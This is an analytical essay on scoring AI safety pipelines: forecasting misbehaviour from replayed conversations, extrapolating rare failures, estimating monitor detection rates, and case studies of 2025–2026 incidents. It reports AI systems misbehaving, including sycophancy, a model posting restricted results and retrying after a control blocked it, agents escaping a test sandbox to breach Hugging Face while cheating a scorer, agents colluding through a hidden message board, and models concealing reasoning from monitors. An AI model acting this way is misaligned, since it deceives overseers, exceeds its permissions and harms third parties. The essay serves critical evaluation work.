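*p* is the forecast rate and *q* is the share of real replies with the fault. For each behaviour, the test subtracts the rival's score from the simulation's, then averages the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore tries every possible combination of signs for these differences and counts how many favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did. With nine kinds of content, there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The final analysis found 24 such combinations, which gives a *p*-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

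That figure came at the end of a complicated history:

| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March 2026, before release | better on 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | better on 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Revised 20 April, after release | better on 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | better on 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | better on 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | better on 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

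Only the March forecasts were a strict forward test, and they passed neither comparison. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found an error in the challenging-prompt estimates and a wrongly copied rate for GPT-5.2. To their credit, they corrected both, although this made the simulation look worse. They also say that the final 0.047 should not count as a confirmatory result. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered but doesn't mention that the ones it reports date from after the release.

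The simulation may still add information, even though it did worse than the old rates. Although the data included 700,000 conversations, the test compared only 20 behaviours in one release. The logarithmic score also gives most weight to common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while leaving out lying about tools would have more than doubled its deficit. The simulation had the smaller proportional error on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 steadier ones.

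A developer could combine the two forecasts, staying close to the old rate unless the simulation shows a large change. But this rule would also have failed for calculator hacking, where the simulation showed a large change in the wrong direction.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by rerunning GPT-5.4 on users' real conversations with that same model. Those conversations already reflect how people use GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap between forecast and outcome comes from the simulated environment.

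Suppose a fault appears in 20 of 100,000 replies when the new model answers old conversations, in 30 when it answers conversations from its own release, and in 60 in real use. Changed usage raises the rate by a factor of 30/20, or 1.5, and the different surroundings in real use raise it by a factor of 60/30, or 2. Together they make the forecast too low by a factor of 3. In other cases, one effect can raise the rate while the other lowers it, so that they partly cancel.

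For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from imperfect imitation of the model's surroundings. With a perfect imitation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from that used to serve real users, a problem they say they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should score much better.

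The finding that changed usage caused the smaller error is harder to generalise, because all these models belong to one series and each replaced a fairly similar predecessor. If a new model could do something that people had never asked of the old one, past conversations would contain no such requests. Usage also shifts between releases. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

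Each replay also stops after one reply, so it leaves out what the user does next, and a user who receives a bad answer may complain, give up or ask for something worse. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Finding new faults without alerting the model

Forecasting the rate of a misbehaviour requires knowing which misbehaviour to count. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release, it detected calculator hacking. The audit would therefore have revealed the problem in time, but this is only one success, on a fairly common fault that the team already knew about.

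For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new faults. The researchers concluded that no new fault was more common than about 2.9 in 100,000 replies. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion therefore assumes that the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times.

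Replays have another advantage over written tests, which is that models have trouble recognising them. A model that knows it is under test may behave better than it would otherwise. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to say whether a conversation was real or a test, and had monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or overseen:

| | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming |
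|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% |

Ordinary benchmarks of coding and mathematics gave themselves away too, with at least 98.9% classified as tests, mostly because of their format.

The comparison used the easiest kind of replay, however, because GPT-5.2 was answering conversations from its own release and the earlier replies were in its own style. In a real forecast, an older model would have written those replies, and a perceptive enough new model might notice. The monitors and several graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with that model, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely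 to put incriminating information there. If that continues, the forecast and measured rates of misbehaviour could both fall while the behaviour stays the same.

### Agents that use tools

A chat reply is easy to regenerate, but an AI agent that writes software may make hundreds of *tool calls*, such as opening a file, running a program or contacting a server. The recorded files and servers have since changed, and running an unreleased model on the live ones could cause the damage that the evaluator wants to forecast.

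Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then asked another model to judge which of two continuations was real and which was simulated. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the imitating model had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the imitation and the judge, so the result applies only to this judge, and a stronger one might still tell the difference.

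The data were about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. When the researchers regenerated GPT-5.4's own work, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. That is a good check on the simulated environment, but a new model may act differently from the old one, and the original record is then much less useful for simulating what happens next. Off-policy evaluation has the same problem when the new policy's actions overlap too little with the old one's.

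OpenAI has used the method in later releases. For example, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break the harassment policy before other safeguards intervene. The card calls the method "still experimental" and warns of significant biases in some estimates. It also estimates that GPT-5.5 misbehaves slightly more than GPT-5.4 on employees' coding tasks, almost always in minor ways. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

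These figures could become a track record if OpenAI published the matching rates after each release. Williams and colleagues score the ChatGPT forecasts only up to GPT-5.4, and for GPT-5.5's coding work they give forecasts without outcomes. As with the hospital alert, even a complete record would leave the most useful warnings unscored, because a forecast alarming enough to stop or change a release never gets an outcome to compare it with.

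### Replays by outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders have to rely on its account. The researchers therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish the conversations.

Forecasts for three GPT-5 models based on 100,000 public WildChat conversations missed the actual rates of misbehaviour by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. An outsider could use them to notice a large difference between models, but would often be wrong about a small one.

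In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) analysed five OpenAI models and found that forecasts from public data had errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents and tools than for the rest. They also report an average error of a factor of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviours, which fits with the first figure only if they calculated the two averages differently. Larger errors for agent and tool behaviours are to be expected, since WildChat consists largely of short chats and 3% of the sample was only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0.

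Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. Eleven of them had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as invented facts, may drive both rankings, so the agreement doesn't establish that ordinary chats can measure a tendency to serious misbehaviour.

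### Failures too rare to replay

Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one such failure (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million replays. Yet a service that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. OpenAI did not expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

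The severe incidents in the running example could be much rarer. If each of the developer's 200 deployments handles a million conversations a year, two incidents a year amount to one in 100 million conversations. Replaying one million conversations would then have a 1% chance of including an incident. To test whether new rules halve the rate, the developer would need about 4.7 billion replays under each set of rules.

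Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling for such failures, but it helps only when the evaluator already knows where they are likely to occur.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that have not yet appeared in any test. A language model can answer the same query in many different ways, so a single safe answer reveals little about the query's risk. If an evaluator draws 10,000 answers and three are harmful, the query's estimated chance of producing a harmful answer, which the paper calls its *elicitation probability*, is about 0.03%. Even when the first answer to every query is safe, some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful one, and evaluators can use the riskiest queries to estimate how the danger grows as more people use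 the model.

The extrapolation relies on *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a large sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, for a transformed version of the risk:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Here *p* is a query's elicitation probability, and ψ rises with *p*. Under the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given ψ falls in a straight line as ψ increases. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. If *Q*(*n*) is the risk that only one query in *n* exceeds, the line implies a power law:

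−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *A* and *k* come from the fitted line. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a risk of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 query has a risk of one in 10,000. Then −ln *Q* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by two-thirds. At 10,000 queries it would be 6.1, a risk of about 0.2%. The riskiest query would have a risk of about 1.7% at 100,000 queries and 6.5% at a million. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and extrapolating to the bottom.

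Small risks also add up, even when no single query looks dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and each is answered once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The main tests concerned requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was still a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimating is the more serious error because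 it may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, whereas overestimating only creates unnecessary work.

To reduce computation, these tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%.

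The longest extrapolation tested was for the combined risk, from 100 queries to 500,000. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That may be true on the graph, but going from 500,000 to five billion adds four powers of ten, more than the method covered in any test. The fit also depends on only ten queries. If one query in ten million uses a trick unlike anything in the test, the line will not reflect it. Brehmer and Strokorb's result applies here too, since good scores on ordinary cases cannot establish the shape of the far tail.

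The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from a single prompt and drew both the test and the simulated deployment from that pool. Real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so their questions can change. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest updating the forecasts after release as new queries come in.

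### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

Jones and colleagues say the closest work to their own is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), a study from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety. In it, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton ask how often a model would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its top choice when this is too rare to see in random tests.

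A language model scores every possible next token, and in this set-up it outputs the one with the highest score. Even when the model doesn't output the rare token, an evaluator can record how far that token's score falls below the highest and fit a curve to the gaps. Suppose the token never appears in a test of 10,000 random inputs, and the gap averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 1. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the model will output the token about once in 3.5 million inputs.

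The estimate depends on the curve. If one input in 100,000 contains a phrase that triggers the token directly, the true rate is about 35 times higher, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 inputs contains the phrase. Wu and Hilton found that extrapolating from a model's internal values beat plain random testing, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token, beat both.

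That work used small models, single tokens and inputs drawn from exactly specified distributions. But a harmful answer can take thousands of forms, and no developer knows the exact distribution of what its users will write.

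## What have real incidents shown about AI safety pipelines?

An incident is an outcome, so an evaluator can use it to score the pipeline that let it happen. She needs to know what the developer's tests predicted, what happened, and what the developer changed afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much of this information for several incidents. They have published far less about uneventful releases and false alarms, which she would also need to estimate how often the same tests were right.

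### A faulty update that tested well

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout finished on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

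OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what reviewers knew before OpenAI released a model update. The automated test results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared users of the new and old versions, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response.

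OpenAI already had a written requirement that its models not be sycophantic, but no release test checked whether they met it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy.

A larger user trial would probably not have helped. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had also added such ratings to the rewards it used to train this update, so the trial partly measured whether training had made the model better at pleasing users. Users' immediate approval was a surrogate for what was good for them, and training on it probably made it a less reliable one.

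This case attracted attention because the launch failed, and one such case is not enough to show that the testers' doubts deserved more weight than the numbers. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year, and does not report how often testers had doubts about the ones that went well. If they had felt uneasy about every update, their unease could not have helped OpenAI tell which one would fail.

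OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### A model that kept trying

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI first gave this model to far fewer people, a limited number of users inside the company.

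An OpenAI model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. It was told to share some results only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way to post them publicly. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and kept trying after a control blocked it. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit such limits. OpenAI paused access to the model.

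OpenAI's engineers then built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. They also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, rather than each action separately, and can pause the work. To check the new safeguards, they replayed "a small set" of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

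OpenAI does not state how many situations it replayed. If there were ten serious cases and the safeguards caught them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate would still be 26%. With 30 cases, it would be 9.5%. These limits assume that the cases are independent, but several may have come from the same weakness.

The improvement could also partly come from how OpenAI chose the cases. Suppose the old safeguards stop half of all misaligned actions, more or less at random, and an evaluator replays 20 actions that they missed. The same safeguards would stop about ten of them the second time, without any improvement. A fairer comparison would apply the old and new safeguards to the same fresh attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not have repeated its earlier actions, because its behaviour is partly random and the engineers could not rebuild each situation perfectly.

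Luck can also affect the severity judgments. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The damage might have been minor anyway. But if the graders judged the case less severe because of the timeout, they were partly scoring luck, as Baron and Hershey's participants did when they rated physicians.

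A more basic problem is that OpenAI tested the safeguards on the incidents that had shaped them. In The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), an engineer who spent decades testing chips and driverless cars argues against validating a fix on the cases used to make it. He recommends dividing possible situations by features such as who gave the instruction, whether the action is reversible, and how far into the task the conflict arises. Testers would then generate random cases of every kind, including ones the engineers had not used in training.

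Three sources of instruction, two kinds of action and three stages of a task make 18 kinds of situation, and a known incident belongs to only one of them. By the rule of three, the safeguards would have to handle 299 cases of each kind without a miss, or about 5,400 in total, to show that they miss less than 1% of cases of each kind.

The same engineer counted the prompts in OpenAI's public tests of its written specification. He found 47 for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause on instructions found in a task's own materials. That clause was central to the public posting, because the task's materials contained an instruction for the model to publish its results. OpenAI also has internal tests for agents, so its real coverage may be better.

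### A monitor that caught everything employees reported

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had described a different monitor, a language model that reads the work of its staff's AI coding agents. OpenAI said this monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, as well as others they had not reported. It raised no alerts at the highest severity over tens of millions of sessions.

If there were 30 million sessions, the absence of alerts at the highest severity puts a 95% upper limit of one in 10 million on the rate of such alerts. The limit on the rate of severe misbehaviour depends on what share of cases the monitor misses. If it detects half of them, the limit is one in 5 million. If it cannot detect a certain kind of severe case, the record sets no limit on that kind. Since the monitor had never flagged a case at the highest severity, its record could not show how well it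 would detect one.

The agreement with employees is more useful, because it gives some evidence about what the monitor misses. *Capture-recapture* is a method for estimating a total from two incomplete counts. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, return them to the water, and see what share of a second catch is marked. For two detectors, the estimate is:

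*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of real cases that the first and second detectors found, and *m* is the number that both found. Suppose a monitor finds 80 cases of misbehaviour and employees report 20, 16 of which the monitor also found. The monitor found 80% of the employees' cases, so its 80 cases are probably about 80% of the total. The formula gives 80 × 20 / 16, or 100 cases. The two detectors found 84 different cases, so about 16 went undetected.

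When the monitor catches every case that employees report, *m* equals *n*₂, and the formula implies that the monitor has missed nothing. This is weaker evidence when there are fewer reports. By the same 95% standard, the monitor's true detection rate could be as low as 55% if employees reported only five cases, or 86% if they reported 20.

The method also assumes the two detectors work independently, meaning the monitor is as likely to catch a case employees miss as any other. Suppose there are also 100 subtle cases, of which the monitor catches 10% and employees notice 2%. On average, the monitor now finds 90 cases, employees find 22, and both find about 16.2. The estimated total is then 122, although there are 200 cases. If neither detector ever noticed the subtle cases, the estimate would stay at 100 no matter how long they ran.

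The estimate can also be too high if employees don't report problems that the monitor has already flagged, because this makes the overlap too small. But OpenAI reported complete overlap, so the main worry is the cases that both detectors miss.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), two of the organisations had not noticed, and neither had Anthropic until it searched its records. An estimate based on what Anthropic and the organisations had originally detected would have left out the intrusions at those two organisations.

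Evaluators can measure a monitor's detection rate without a second detector by planting known examples of misbehaviour in ordinary traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, its detection rate for such cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. Evaluators can plant examples of the highest severity, which may never appear in ordinary traffic. They can also see whether the people who receive the alerts respond properly.

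However, the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour she thought to plant. If her examples are cruder than what a capable model would do, the monitor will look better than it is.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The coding monitor's clean record was also limited because it covered only coding. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began in an evaluation. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than on research work such as training and evaluation.

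OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents escaped their isolated environment, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat on the test. The incident is therefore evidence about how well OpenAI contains its experiments, and much weaker evidence about the protections on its released products.

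OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

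METR had given a general warning in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected that agents would be able to make them substantially more robust within months.

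The direction of that forecast looks right, but it is hard to score. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so the breach was not quite the event METR described, and METR wrote "plausibly" instead of giving a probability. METR also allowed companies to withdraw from the exercise without public notice, so a future report of this kind might omit the developer with the worst findings.

OpenAI's own staff and systems gave much more specific warnings:

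| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
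| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the 7 July restart, and Hugging Face's production systems were breached on 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause.

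The pipeline detected trouble several times before the breach, but the response was too weak. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders should treat that judgement with caution, because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were false alarms. Even so, a high false-alarm rate would not necessarily justify letting the run continue. If a breach does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a breach is above roughly one in 1,000. A rule that produced 499 needless stops for every breach it prevented would then be worth following. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then the responders knew how far the compromise had gone.

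Other evidence was available, but nobody had combined it. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had also increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and some had earned rewards for it. OpenAI discovered this trend when it reviewed old records after the breach.

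### Would the new safeguards have worked?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also ran its coding product's automated reviewer on records of the attack, which flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. In preliminary experiments on a new test, the coding product's usual instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%.

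The first two claims are back-tests on a single incident, which OpenAI had studied before it expanded its monitoring. Neither claim includes a false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every unusual action would also have caught this attack, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

OpenAI has since changed its response rules and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also adding automated probes, a form of planted test case, to regularly test whether its controls work.

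The new arrangements may have had a forward test on 20 September. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that an agent in a training run escaped its environment and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, detection had improved greatly, but the response took twice as long as the two 30-minute targets combined. This is only one event, but OpenAI could not have tuned its safeguards to it beforehand.

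Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly established whether its changes address the causes of the July breach. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigators to assess whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, an assessment METR says could take weeks or months.

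### Incidents that nobody had looked for

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the three intrusions it found. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The intrusions involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

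The intrusions dated back to April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months. A developer that had reported no incidents by early July might have contained its models well, or might not have checked for intrusions. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), misconfigured test environments caused the intrusions, and Anthropic temporarily halted some training, tightened its security and reorganised.

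Public counts also depend on what developers disclose. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The claim is unproven, and it does not describe 80 successful attacks. If it is right, anyone who used the public record to score OpenAI's pipeline would have seen at most about a third of the incidents. A developer that searches harder or discloses more will appear to be getting worse, even if its models are improving.

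Incident counts also depend on how developers classify incidents. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Somebody counting misalignment incidents in July could have left out the most severe one OpenAI has found.

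At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. As with a jailed defendant, nobody will learn whether the decision prevented harm, because there will be no release to observe. The public record of OpenAI's release decisions therefore includes mistaken approvals, such as the GPT-4o update, but cannot include mistaken refusals.

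### Learning from limited deployment

OpenAI concludes from its experience with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It argues that developers should therefore start with limited, monitored use, pause when problems appear, turn the failures into new tests, and only then expand access.

A pilot works well for finding fairly common faults. If a model misbehaves in one session in 1,000, a pilot of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Fixing it before the model handles a million sessions prevents about 1,000 failures. OpenAI found the long-running model's faults while few people were using it, but discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy only after a full release.

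A pilot will usually miss rarer faults. If the model misbehaves in one session in 100,000, the same 3,000 sessions have a 3% chance of revealing it, and the developer should expect ten failures in the first million sessions. A pilot also works only if the model doesn't hide its faults. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, points out that the agents in the July breach were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. She thinks future agents could hide their actions better, so a later warning may be less clear.

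The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the long-running model, but argues that learning from deployment is dangerous if the developer only patches each problem as it appears. In his view, OpenAI became more likely to catch the model getting around restrictions but did not remove its tendency to do so. In early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and agents found another within about a day, which supports his argument.

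Some evidence suggests a deeper cause in how models are scored and rewarded. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two colleagues analysed the scoring of the July test. An agent that could not solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. In a separate Anthropic experiment, a model that had repeatedly been rewarded for shortcuts became more willing to break rules in new situations. If rewards like these make models more inclined to cheat, better containment will not remove that inclination. OpenAI has also announced changes to its training, including rewards that discourage cheating, but only its models' behaviour in new situations can show whether those changes work.

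The most serious objection is that some harms cannot be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted publicly, but others had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest drew on them. That did little damage, but Hugging Face could not retrieve its private code, and it had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A limited deployment limits harm only while its containment holds, and a test of a model's ability to break into computer systems strains that containment the most.

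Slow harms are a problem even when they are reversible. If the AI developer in the running example ran a small, month-long trial of each deployment, only about 5% of the severe incidents the trial caused would come to light before it ended.
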